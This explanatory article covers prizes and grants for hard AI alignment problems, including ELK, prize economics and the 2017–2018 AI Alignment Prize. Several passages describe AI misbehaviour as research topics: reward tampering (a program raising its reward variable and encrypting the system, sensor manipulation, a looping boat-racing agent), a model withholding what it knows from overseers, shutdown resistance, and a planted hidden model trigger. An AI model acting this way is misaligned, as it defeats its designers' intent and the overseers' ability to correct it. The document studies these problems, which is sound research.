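# Prizes and long-term grants for hard AI alignment problems

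## Why some funders pay separately for hard alignment problems

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds that these systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. It also warns that methods that work on today's models may stop working on more capable ones. Since 2017, a few funders have set money aside for what they regard as the field's hard problems. Some offer prizes, awarded after the work is done to whoever did it best or first met a stated condition. Some give grants beforehand to people whose plans and record look good.

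### What makes a problem hard

Many alignment problems are not hard in the sense these funders mean. In sycophancy, for example, a chatbot agrees with a user's stated belief even though it is false. Researchers can write prompts that elicit this, count how often the model agrees, change its training and count again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do most of the work on sycophancy and nine other failures that have public benchmarks. The agents proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, received a score, and repeated the process for up to two days. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result.

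Twenty-eight experienced researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But the agents could get these results only because every attempt was scored.

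Suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show, and has worked out that somebody has replaced the camera feed with a convincing fake. Its overseers look at the feed and see nothing wrong. They would like to train the AI to report the fake, but they can only reward answers that look right to them, and "nothing is wrong" looks right. This problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) reported that ARC could describe, for every training strategy it had thought of, a case in which the model would answer badly despite knowing better. ARC left open whether such cases come up in practice.

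Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp when people can verify success and experts agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy when reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

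Alignment researchers would like to measure whether a very capable system does something seriously harmful once people deploy it, but nobody can run that experiment safely. So they test weaker models, or stage situations that might lead a model to lie, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the system they worry about. Bowkis and colleagues compare this with physics, where researchers eventually dropped the luminiferous aether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, after Michelson and Morley's experiments. The aether theory did little harm in the meantime, but a wrong theory of alignment might do more before researchers corrected it.

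Soares uses "hard" a little differently in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He is concerned with the point at which a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many kinds of new situations but its good behaviour does not. A method could pass every test available today and still fail at that point. Both uses of "hard" cover problems that people think will matter for much more capable systems, have no agreed method, and give few quick results. People disagree about which problems belong on the list.

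### The claim about incentives

One argument for separate funding is that the usual route into the field steers people away from hard problems. Newcomers typically get a few months of funding, through a training programme or a short grant. Funders then decide whether to keep paying them based on their output, preferably a paper. Problems with quick feedback yield output in that time, but hard ones mostly don't. So even when everyone is diligent and honest, people who picked a hard problem switch to another or leave, while those who picked a more tractable one stay and train the next group.

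In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that "selection effects favor people doing easy things" and illustrates this with two invented researchers. Alice spends months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He produces toy but tangible results, and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth calls this outcome streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

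The post gives a plausible model of how a field could drift, but it contains no count of who works on what. Wentworth also says that, as far as the model goes, the easy things might be the right things to work on. He describes a second mechanism that money would not obviously fix. People glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to solve it, and flinch towards something easier. A longer grant would have kept Alice employed, but it would not have given her an idea. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical depth of a physics postdoc.

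The claim that hard alignment problems are neglected goes back to the earliest of these schemes. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, described the problem as "difficult, important and under-studied". Christiano paid for that prize and, for a separate fund, listed topics he thought likely to be neglected. In *AI alignment topics*, he expected the money to go to subjects outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, wrote that "almost nobody is focusing on the technical challenges that seem most central" to him.

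In the most recent statement from a funder, *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms (2026) writes that "nearly all AI safety funding goes to evals, control, or interpretability". Evals test what a model can and will do, control means getting safe use out of a model one does not trust, and interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Harms gives no figures, and "nearly all" seems strong given that a UK-led programme had by then put millions into alignment projects in mathematics, learning theory and economics. A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* makes the more modest and more plausible claim that interpretability is popular because researchers can make progress, define a project and find out quickly whether it worked, while most of the directions that might help with far more capable systems offer none of these advantages.

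### The case for following the feedback

Many alignment researchers think the complaint is backwards. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, agreed that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably and that the field was not on track. But he saw this as a machine learning problem that researchers can study with real experiments, which improve as the models do. Herd (2026), in *Almost nobody is funded to figure out what work would solve*, asked for more paid work on which problems matter, and a member of an alignment team replied that the clearest signal comes from trying an idea and "seeing where reality pushes back". A later reviewer of Wentworth's post called much of what he describes correct prioritisation. If two problems matter about equally and researchers can make progress on only one, they should probably work on that one.

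Hard problems may also yield so little because nobody has stated them properly. AI Alignment Awards, a contest that opened in 2022, set two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, where a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI that does useful work and neither resists nor seeks being switched off. The organisers conceded that the field had not defined either problem well enough for precise grading, and they offered money for better definitions. Specialists also disagreed about whether the shutdown problem was still open. In a comment on the announcement, a researcher who had published on it said that the technical side was mostly solved, in papers with proofs that few people in the community wanted to read, and that the open question was how to make companies use the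 methods.

Wentworth, in the discussion under Herd's post, doubted that anyone had "ever even come close to conveying the hard problems" to people without some prior sense of them. That fits his view that the problems are real and difficult to explain, but it fits the sceptics' view about as well.

Much of this depends on whether evidence from present models carries over to much more capable ones, which no available experiment can settle in advance. If it does, Bob's toy results are early progress and Alice was right to stop. But if Soares is right about the jump, those results may be of little use once models are much more capable.

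ARC's own history gives some support to both camps. ARC admitted that the rules of its 2022 contest were not fully precise. By 2026, it wrote that it now looked possible to make progress on some of its core problems "by hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means repeatedly trying to improve a score. So a vague hard problem can apparently become precise, at least in part. ARC credits the change to how its research had developed. But the metric concerns networks with random weights, which ARC treats as a first step towards trained networks, and the next step may not succeed.

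A funder can stay neutral on most of this and still have a reason to act if it believes that hard problems get less attention than they deserve. That belief is easier to hold now that AI agents can reduce measurable failures cheaply. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against the $150 they paid human researchers, though they caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Human time looks most valuable on problems where progress can't be scored. If the funder's belief is wrong, though, the scheme does some damage. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, warns that a prize can draw people to its topic from more important work.

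### The main schemes

The schemes in the table differ most in what triggers payment, and some of the sums need explaining. Mowshowitz and Slepnev first announced $5,000, but a history page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, lists $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000 for the four rounds. These add up to $60,000, although the page gives the total as $50,000. Entrants to the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit algorithms that predict a neural network's average output from its weights, instead of running the network on many sampled inputs. AIcrowd, the contest platform that hosts the challenge, lists a pool of $100,000, and its *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced another $50,000.

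The Alignment Project is the only scheme here that offers only grants, and it is by far the largest. Governments, charities and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, fund it. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives the range of individual awards. Two of the smaller schemes each support a single line of research. ALTER, a non-profit, supports the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of alignment from learning theory. Harms's fund supports work on corrigibility, which means that an AI keeps the people it works for in charge and able to correct it.

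| Scheme | Year | Funder | Sum | Rule for winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–2019 | Paul Christiano (first round) | $60,000 over four rounds | Best new ideas about alignment in publicly posted work, as the organisers see it |
| ARC's ELK prize | 2022 | ARC | $5,000 to $50,000 per winner | A training strategy that ARC's known counterexamples do not break |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–2023 | Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker | Up to $100,000 per prize, mostly $1,000 to $20,000 | Judges' view of a short essay on either set problem |
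| ALTER's prize | 2023 | ALTER | $50,000 | Best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda |
| Alignment Project | From 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Expert reviewers choose among proposals |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | 2026 | ARC, with AIcrowd | $100,000, then $50,000 more | Lowest squared error within a computing limit; a smaller prize for the best algorithmic idea |
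| Corrigibility Research Fund | 2026 | Peter McCluskey, through the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure | At least $200,000, about half of it in prizes | The manager picks the best work done in 2026; grants on application |

### What would count as success

What counts as good work depends on a scheme's aim. ARC wrote in 2022 that a major purpose of its contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so an instructive failure could count in the contest's favour. Such failures are less useful to the White-Box Estimation Challenge because it seeks better algorithms. AI Alignment Awards hoped to find promising researchers, raise awareness and make progress on its two problems, so it could do well on one aim and badly on another.

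Judges then have to tell good entries from bad ones. This is especially difficult for hard problems, because the flawed judgement that Bowkis and colleagues describe affects judges as much as entrants. Delaney points out that a precise technical criterion encourages entrants to meet its wording but not its intent, while a panel uses up experts' time and rewards entrants who guess what the judges like. Picking the wrong winners wastes the prize money and also misleads everyone watching, since they take the winners as a model of good work.

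The claim about incentives concerns what people choose to work on, so the last test is whether a scheme changes those choices. A contest could attract excellent entries and judge them perfectly, yet fail this test because the winners would have written the same papers anyway. A scheme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. Delaney concedes in a footnote that a prize will not necessarily have caused the work that wins it. Harms has an unusually concrete hope that, a year on, several people will think of corrigibility as their subfield. Anyone could count them, but the count would not show how many were already heading there.

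## Choosing between a prize and a grant, and setting the sum

A funder who wants people to work on hard problems has to decide who should bear the loss if the work fails. The funder bears it under a grant, but the researchers bear it under a prize, because the funder pays only for a result. Economists call grants push funding and prizes pull funding.

A funder can award a grant well only if it knows who could do the work, and can offer a prize only if it knows what a good result would look like and roughly what that result is worth. The economist Brian Wright modelled this choice in 1983. According to a summary by Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes, he concluded that grants and contracts suit predictable work, while prizes suit problems that are difficult but well short of a speculative moonshot. Hard alignment problems may be too speculative for a prize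 by that standard.

### When a prize makes sense

In his 2026 essay, Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, a valid solution is easy to verify, and publicity is available and welcome. He adds that would-be entrants may be too poor or too cautious to work unpaid.

Hard alignment problems seem to meet the condition about unpredictable winners, because they have no agreed method and it is hard to say who will find one. Research on software contests suggests that this favours an open call. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 9,661 of these contests and found that extra competitors lowered the average entrant's performance but raised the odds of one exceptional entry. The gain outweighed the loss for problems that drew on several fields.

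But a prize can attract outsiders only if they understand the question. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy described much of the work motivated by fear of catastrophe as "practically incomprehensible to even very intelligent outsiders" in *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. If only a few dozen people can follow a problem, a funder could write to all of them and offer grants instead.

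Verification is a bigger obstacle. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to some narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. He is more hopeful about prizes for hardware that checks what a data centre is computing, and for some interpretability puzzles. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model. They could check answers easily because they had planted the trigger themselves, whereas nobody has a solution to the shutdown problem to compare entries against.

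A funder can avoid this problem by rewarding something narrower that it can measure, but then entrants have little reason to care about anything else. In a 2018 model of technology prizes by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, a prize alone leads inventors to neglect qualities that the rules cannot capture, such as ease of use. Letting the winner keep the patent helps, because customers will pay for those qualities. A sound theory of alignment has no comparable market, so a badly chosen measure would do more damage in an alignment prize.

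Publicity would probably help a field that needs more people, although it has drawbacks that grow with the size of the prize. Prizes also encourage entrants to keep early results to themselves, so several teams may work out the same intermediate step. Delaney suggests smaller awards for partial results and promising failures, provided the winners share what they found.

### What a prize is worth to an entrant

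An entrant can estimate what a contest pays with a short sum:

*expected pay per hour = chance of winning × prize ÷ hours of work*

Suppose a researcher with no savings has an idea that needs 1,000 hours of work, or about six months. One funder offers her a $50,000 salary grant, and another offers a $50,000 prize. The grant pays her a certain $50 an hour. If she has a one-in-ten chance of winning the prize, it pays $5 an hour on average, so it would have to be $500,000 to match the grant.

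Even then she could not enter. If she spends $3,000 a month on rent and food, she needs $18,000 to cover the six months before judging, and she has a 90% chance of never getting it back. A researcher with a university salary or a rich spouse could take the same bet. So a prize for long work partly selects for people who can already support themselves, and anyone hoping to live on prizes would need large savings.

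Applying for a grant is also a gamble, but a smaller one. If an application takes 20 hours and one in five succeeds, an applicant risks 20 hours of work instead of 1,000.

A prize compares better with a grant when entries are short. Suppose the $50,000 prize goes to the best written proposal, and a proposal takes 40 hours. A researcher with a one-in-ten chance of winning has an expected return of $125 an hour, well above the grant, and risks a week of work. ARC's 2022 contest asked for written proposals of this kind rather than finished research.

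A bigger prize also attracts more entrants, which lowers each entrant's chance of winning. If all entrants are equally good and value their time at $50 an hour, a $50,000 prize can cover 1,000 hours of work in total, enough for one six-month project or 25 one-week entries. Any further hours have to come from people who want something besides the money or who overrate their chances. A funder can check a proposed sum by dividing it by a reasonable hourly wage and working out how many serious entries those hours would allow.

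Delaney sees an advantage in paying late, because a funder whose investments are growing fast could more than double what it can eventually give away. A reader of the essay objected that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, an entrant values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, and the funder gains nothing by waiting. Someone who needs the money for rent will probably value a later payment even less.

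The funder also has to pay to run the prize. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, an evidence review by the research group Rethink Priorities, cites a prize expert's warning that a $50,000 award may cost $500,000 or more a year to run, including publicity, nominations and administration. He said that this varies with the kind of prize. A contest announced on a few forums should cost far less, but hard problems need expert judges, whose time is scarce.

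Some of that money might do more good if the organisers spent it on finding entrants. In a comment on Delaney's essay, a reader named Austin argued that people who like prizes underestimate the work of chasing possible entrants, giving fast feedback and making it easy to take part, which he thought mattered much more than a big pot of money. As evidence, he said that the blog Astral Codex Ten's book review contest is very good at finding talented writers, while some very well-paid essay prizes from Open Philanthropy "weren't that good". This is one person's impression of contests with different aims. Another reader replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

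A prize can also help find someone to hire. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Dwarkesh offered $20,000 for blog posts and said he wanted to hire a research collaborator. This avoids much of the problem of entrants having to fund their own work, because they risk only a short piece of work and the best entrant may then get a salary for the long work.

### What studies of prizes in other fields found

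Most arguments for prizes rest on famous cases. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists prizes offered in advance for a well-specified goal, based on 10 to 12 hours of research. All five stand-alone prizes in its table were won, including the Orteig Prize, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, and a 2005 driverless-vehicle contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the list is incomplete, and people are more likely to remember prizes that somebody won. Most of the goals were in aviation and transport, where judges could watch a machine succeed or fail.

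The seven Millennium Problems in mathematics, each of which has carried a $1 million prize since 2000, are the closest parallel to alignment theory. Mathematicians agreed on what would count as a solution, yet by August 2022 only one problem had a winner, Grigori Perelman, who declined the money.

The famous cases can also mislead. Khan, in *Inventing Prizes*, says the same of several standard examples, including the Longitude Prize, which Britain offered in 1714 for a way to find a ship's position at sea. AI Impacts lists it as awarded to John Harrison, but Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, writes that it was never paid out. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, give an account that explains the disagreement: Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s and waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

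Brunt and colleagues studied the contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards. It announced most of its prizes a year ahead and tested the entries rigorously. Reaping machines, for example, had to cut crops on a working farm. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because none worked well enough, and they awarded it to an improved machine the next year.

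Doubling the total prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more. The number of prizes mattered more than their value. Doubling the number while holding the average value fixed was associated with 23% more entrants, and raising the value of each prize with slightly fewer.

The effect on invention itself is less certain. The economists counted patents in each category and found no clear effect over the whole century, but they did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among types of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. They trust the results from these years most because the society could not choose to offer prizes where invention was already booming. In that period, doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents, and an extra medal with about 8% more. The medal result weakens when the calculation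 also includes prize money.

Brunt and colleagues also checked whether inventors had merely switched from other kinds of machinery, and found no sign of it. They caution that some inventors may have patented more only to protect ideas they were about to exhibit, or delayed inventions until it was their category's turn.

The cash prizes averaged about a third of the sale price of a single machine, so they can hardly have covered the cost of the work. Winners also gained a mark of quality that helped them sell their machines. Alignment theorists have no similar product to sell, though a respected prize might help them get a job or a grant.

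The Royal Society of Arts had a worse experience. Between 1754 and 1782 it proposed about 6,000 premiums and paid only about a third of them. Its offers of several hundred pounds for growing hemp in the American colonies drew no applications. It first offered £10 for marbled paper, then raised this to £100 when possible applicants complained that the method was worth far more commercially. It also paid for a method of making a red dye, discovered that it did not work, offered the premium again and paid for another method that failed.

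Khan sampled about 2,500 of the society's awards and compared them with patent records. The society did not give prizes for patented inventions, and inventors with commercially valuable ideas typically chose patents instead. The prizes therefore tended to attract less valuable inventions. Something similar could happen in alignment if the most capable people already have well-paid jobs, because a cash prize would matter least to them.

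These two societies differed in their rules, their judges and what they rewarded, so their records do not settle whether prizes work. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* found only one study, the one on agriculture, that tried to establish that prizes for a set goal caused more innovation. The reviewers believed the direction of its result but doubted how much it reveals about modern prizes. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, also found few studies of whether the rewarded innovation would have happened without the prize. Challenge Works, whose business is prizes, concedes that the evidence is still limited.

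One newer study followed more than 1,600 scientists, some of whom had entered DARPA's 2005 contest. Over the next decade, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year relative to non-participants. Another study covered 405 scientific prizes for past achievements. In the five to ten years after an award, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than similar topics. A funder of hard alignment problems wants something close to this growth. But prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching topics on their past can't easily rule this out.

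Graff Zivin and Lyons tested how to divide prize money by randomly assigning entrants in a software contest to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten prizes with the same total. About a third of the people in each group submitted something, and average quality was similar. Judges rated the entries for the single prize as more novel overall. Teams' projects were about 25% more novel, while projects by people working alone were no more novel.

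In a series of contests, though, a single prize can discourage people who won nothing the first time. Hofstetter and colleagues found that they put less effort into the next round and were less inventive. This probably matters more to a funder trying to keep researchers in a small field than to a company running a one-off contest. Several modest prizes look like the better default, with one large prize reserved for when teams need a reason to take a big risk.

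### Proposals for prizes of millions or billions

Some people have proposed much larger sums. Karnofsky asked what alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize. The figure was only illustrative, but he thought funders worried about the long-term future would be keen to launch a well-designed prize on that scale. A prize this large might draw eminent mathematicians and computer scientists who would never apply for an alignment grant, and it would cost little in prize money if nobody solved the problem.

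He thought a result might be suitable if it would reveal a lot about how difficult alignment is, if it would improve the odds of advanced AI being aligned, or if working towards it would make many people's research more valuable. But he thought finding such a result would depend largely on comparing research agendas and arguing about which mattered most. He knew of fewer than ten people doing that, even part-time, and nobody using it to design a prize. He wrote in *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* that it would be "pretty unfortunate" to launch the prize and soon realise that a different one would have been better.

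The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had suggested some concrete targets. One was to reverse-engineer an entire neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model from 2014. Another was to make image recognition almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without making it worse on ordinary ones. Judges could test fairly directly whether an entry met the second target, but it is unclear whether meeting it would help much with far more capable systems.

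Rethink Priorities examined the idea in early autumn 2022, in a separate study that took a junior researcher about 16 hours. He was mildly in favour, provided that someone ran the contest especially well. To estimate how much research a prize might attract, he started with a guess that one of the Millennium Problems had drawn a million hours, and multiplied it by seven to cover them all. He then supposed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would draw a fortieth of that total, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of research, and a $100 million prize about $570 if it drew as many hours.

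According to the study, these are guesses based on other guesses. The Millennium Problems also had prestige among mathematicians that an alignment contest would have to build. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. The large prize is better than a salary only if it attracts exceptional people, if its fame brings others into the field, or if nobody wins and the funder keeps the money. The study warns that in the last case, alignment research might lose credibility.

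The study listed other risks. Newcomers might advance what AI systems can do instead of making them safer, and a badly chosen question could send many people in a useless direction. A colleague of the author doubted that people strongly motivated by the money would be the best researchers. Most entrants would have to come from outside alignment, since otherwise the prize would mainly move existing researchers from one problem to another. The study noted that very large salaries might work better because they secure full-time work, while a contest might get ten hours of somebody's attention.

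A prize depends on a workable winning condition. Delaney sketches a prize of perhaps billions that would pay out when a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed, with a high degree of certainty, that someone had solved alignment. This avoids the need for a technical specification. But Rethink Priorities credits the alignment researcher Mark Xu with the opposite advice, that entrants need to know what would win and that the approval of a few alignment researchers is too vague a target. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the problem is not ready for a prize of this size. Delaney prefers to reward smaller advances, since he expects many of them before a full solution.

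One of his readers proposed awarding money without setting a question in advance. For each of ten years, ten juries would decide who had done most that year to make things go well, with the juries meeting one to ten years afterward. Each jury would have $10 million to give, for a total of $1 billion. Early mistakes would matter less, because later juries could correct them. But researchers would have to guess what jurors would value a decade later, and whoever chose the jurors would hold most of the power.

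*Convincing All Capability Researchers* quotes a proposal that combines grants with a prize. It would pay each of the world's thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million to work on alignment for three months, and offer another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. Paying up front means researchers don't have to fund their own work, but the payments would total $1 billion. According to the proposal, the researchers "probably won't make any progress" but will come away more likely to believe that the problem is real. A funder should therefore compare the proposal's cost with that of other ways of persuading people.

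### If the funder fails before paying

A funder may be unable to pay a prize it has promised. On 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed, the whole team behind the Future Fund resigned. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

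The fund had also been running the AI Worldview Prize, an essay contest with a top award of $1.5 million. In the discussion *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced*, one person who had already spent a lot of time on an entry asked other funders to offer more, smaller prizes instead. He pointed out that the smaller prizes had been the realistic incentive, because the top award required an essay to change experts' estimates by a very large amount and had always been unlikely to go to anyone.

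The collapse hurt grantees as well, but a researcher on a grant with regular instalments can stop when the money stops, and will usually have been paid for most of the work so far. A contest entrant has done all the work before any money is due. The entrant's expected pay should therefore also be multiplied by the chance that the funder will still be able to pay. If that chance is 80%, a $50,000 prize is worth the same to an entrant as a $40,000 prize from a funder who is certain to pay.

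Delaney recommends setting up a prize through a reputable organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy. A funder could go further and hand the money to an independent trustee before the contest opens. This is easy for a $50,000 contest that lasts a few months, but for a $1 billion prize with no closing date it conflicts with one of the arguments for paying late, which is that the funder can earn high returns while waiting. Safe assets will not earn those returns, and if the funder leaves the money in risky ones, the entrants share the risk.

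## Open calls with no set problem: the AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018

A funder who can't specify a solution in advance can still invite work and pay for the best of it. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize this way for four rounds, all funded by Paul Christiano. Entrants publicly posted technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment before a deadline and sent the organisers a link. The organisers chose the winners without setting a problem or publishing a scoring scheme. No institution backed the prize, and a reader who asked about contributing tax-efficiently was told that it was "just us".

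### The four rounds

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Pool first announced | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) wrote in *Announcement* that the first round had brought in far more than they had hoped for, and they tripled the prize money. They guaranteed a pool of at least $10,000 for each later round, with at least $5,000 for the top entry. They also offered feedback on early entries when they had time. Some people still misunderstood what they could submit. After the first results, one reader wrote that it had never occurred to them that blog posts might count.

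At first, one person could enter several pieces. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), entered four posts in the second round because he couldn't decide which was best, and the organisers accepted them all. When entries dropped in the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months was too short. They kept the fourth round open for more than twice as long and limited each person to one entry.

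Only ten entries arrived, or about two a month, compared with about 20 a month in the first round. Part of the drop may be due to how the organisers counted, since they reported entries in the first two rounds and participants in the third. But they were sure that interest was fading.

### What the organisers rewarded

Garrabrant won the first round with *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts the ways this can happen, and the organisers thought this new breakdown of a familiar idea was very valuable.

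Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the second round with a much longer piece of work. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, studied agents that learn to act so as to earn more of a numerical reward. They defined misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's score for what happens and its designer's score, given how the agent behaves. They then proved a simple inequality:

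*value to the designer ≥ agent's success by its own standard − misalignment*

The inequality guarantees that a capable agent with a small misalignment will benefit its designer. It guarantees very little when the misalignment is large, though the agent might still be useful. Everitt and Hutter thought this was true of most AI systems in 2018, which had badly aligned goals but were too limited to pursue them to extremes.

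Everitt and Hutter look for sources of misalignment by drawing a diagram of everything between an agent's actions and its reward. For each part, they ask whether it could be wrong or misleading to begin with, and whether the agent could tamper with it. In one invented case, a program that looks after a computer system notices that a variable in memory tracks its reward perfectly. It raises the variable and begins encrypting the whole system so that nobody can lower the variable again. In another, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt points its sensors at a clean part of the room. In one of their real cases, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats.

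Everitt and Hutter also suggest partial remedies. An ordinary agent of this kind values any future in which its reward signal is high, including one where it has rewritten the function that computes the reward. They describe an agent that instead scores possible futures with its current reward function. Rewriting the function earns nothing under the current one, so the agent has no incentive to do it. It could still cheat by interfering with its cameras. The organisers praised the paper for its detail and rigour, and for tying together a lot of earlier work. Everitt and Hutter replaced it with a new paper a year later.

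Vanessa Kosoy, also at MIRI, won prizes in the first two rounds for mathematical work on learning agents. Her first-round entries included a limit on how badly a certain kind of learner can do and an explanation of why the method fails in arbitrary environments. She then won the third round and $7,500 with an essay setting out her whole learning-theoretic agenda. The organisers found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. They most valued her explanation of why she was working on her chosen problems, which was concrete enough for others to disagree with productively.

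That seems a good reason to reward an essay about a hard problem, because few people can join a research programme whose purpose they don't understand. The agenda also lasted. Kosoy was lecturing on it to trainee researchers in 2024, and ALTER's prize was for contributions to it.

In the last round, Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared one of two $7,500 first prizes for *Embedded Agency*, a sequence of posts about agents that are part of the world they act in. In the usual mathematical models, the agent is separate from the world and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter point out that real agents are rarely this separate. Events in the world can damage an agent's internal workings, and an intelligent agent may be able to change its own reward function by acting on the world. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave no reasons in *Announcement* for choosing this work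 or any of the other winners in that round.

In earlier rounds, the organisers mostly cited clear writing, a fresh angle or good discussion as their reasons. They gave John Maxwell $2,000 because they found the philosophical ideas around his proposal intriguing, even though they said they "aren't fans" of the overall proposal. Alexander Turner won second prize in the third round for posts on how to stop an AI from causing unwanted side effects, and the organisers were especially happy with how much good discussion the posts started.

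In his feedback, Slepnev also repeatedly told entrants to build on things people understand, such as mathematics, and not to treat human values or empathy as ready-made parts. This advice wasn't in the rules, but he posted it publicly while the second round was open.

Over the four rounds, 14 people won the 17 awards. Garrabrant and Kosoy each won three times and Turner won twice. Their awards, including the one Garrabrant shared with Demski, made up $38,000 of the $60,000.

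### Paying for work already under way

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced the second round's results, one reader objected to the top award. Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper was already under way and happened to come out during the contest. The reader saw no point in paying for it if the prize was meant to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

Christiano replied that his long-term goal was "a world where high-quality work on alignment is consistently funded". If he refused to pay for work that would have happened anyway, he said, the money would just stay with him instead of going to the researcher. He also expected that such a rule would force every winner to make it look as though the prize had prompted the work, which would make it very hard to find out when it really had. He already wished researchers felt less pressure of this kind.

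Others agreed with him for different reasons. One argued that if the aim was to make alignment research more prestigious, the winners' motives didn't matter, so long as people trusted the organisers to pick the most useful work. Another thought an ideal prize would reward both usefulness and counterfactual effect, but saw no way to select for counterfactual effect without odd side effects.

The objector agreed that the boundary was fuzzy in general but thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side of it. When asked how to phrase a rule, the objector said entrants would learn to game one and preferred to leave such cases to the judges' discretion.

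A strict rule against work begun before the round opened would have excluded Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* as well as Everitt and Hutter's paper, though the prize probably made much more difference to Garrabrant's post. About a fifth of the post had been in his drafts folder for months, and he said that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the contest and that finishing it had started him writing publicly. Kosoy said she would probably not have written her agenda essay without the prize, or would have written it much later, because she usually avoids publishing anything without substantial theorems.

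Christiano's argument is strongest for a prize that people expect to last. A researcher who is confident that good work will still earn money next year can start a slow project now. But the organisers announced each new round only after judging the previous one, so nobody could count on a prize two rounds ahead.

After the last round, a commenter made a similar point in defence of giving early prizes to established researchers. The commenter wrote that these prizes would be a waste of money in themselves, but could change behaviour once promising newcomers saw a steady stream of awards and worked to compete for them. That might take more than a year, so the commenter wanted organisers to commit in advance to paying prizes for a substantial time, and admitted that this would take a lot of money and trust. The AI Alignment Prize closed after 14 months, when at least one person was still working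 on an entry for the next round.

### Why the organisers stopped

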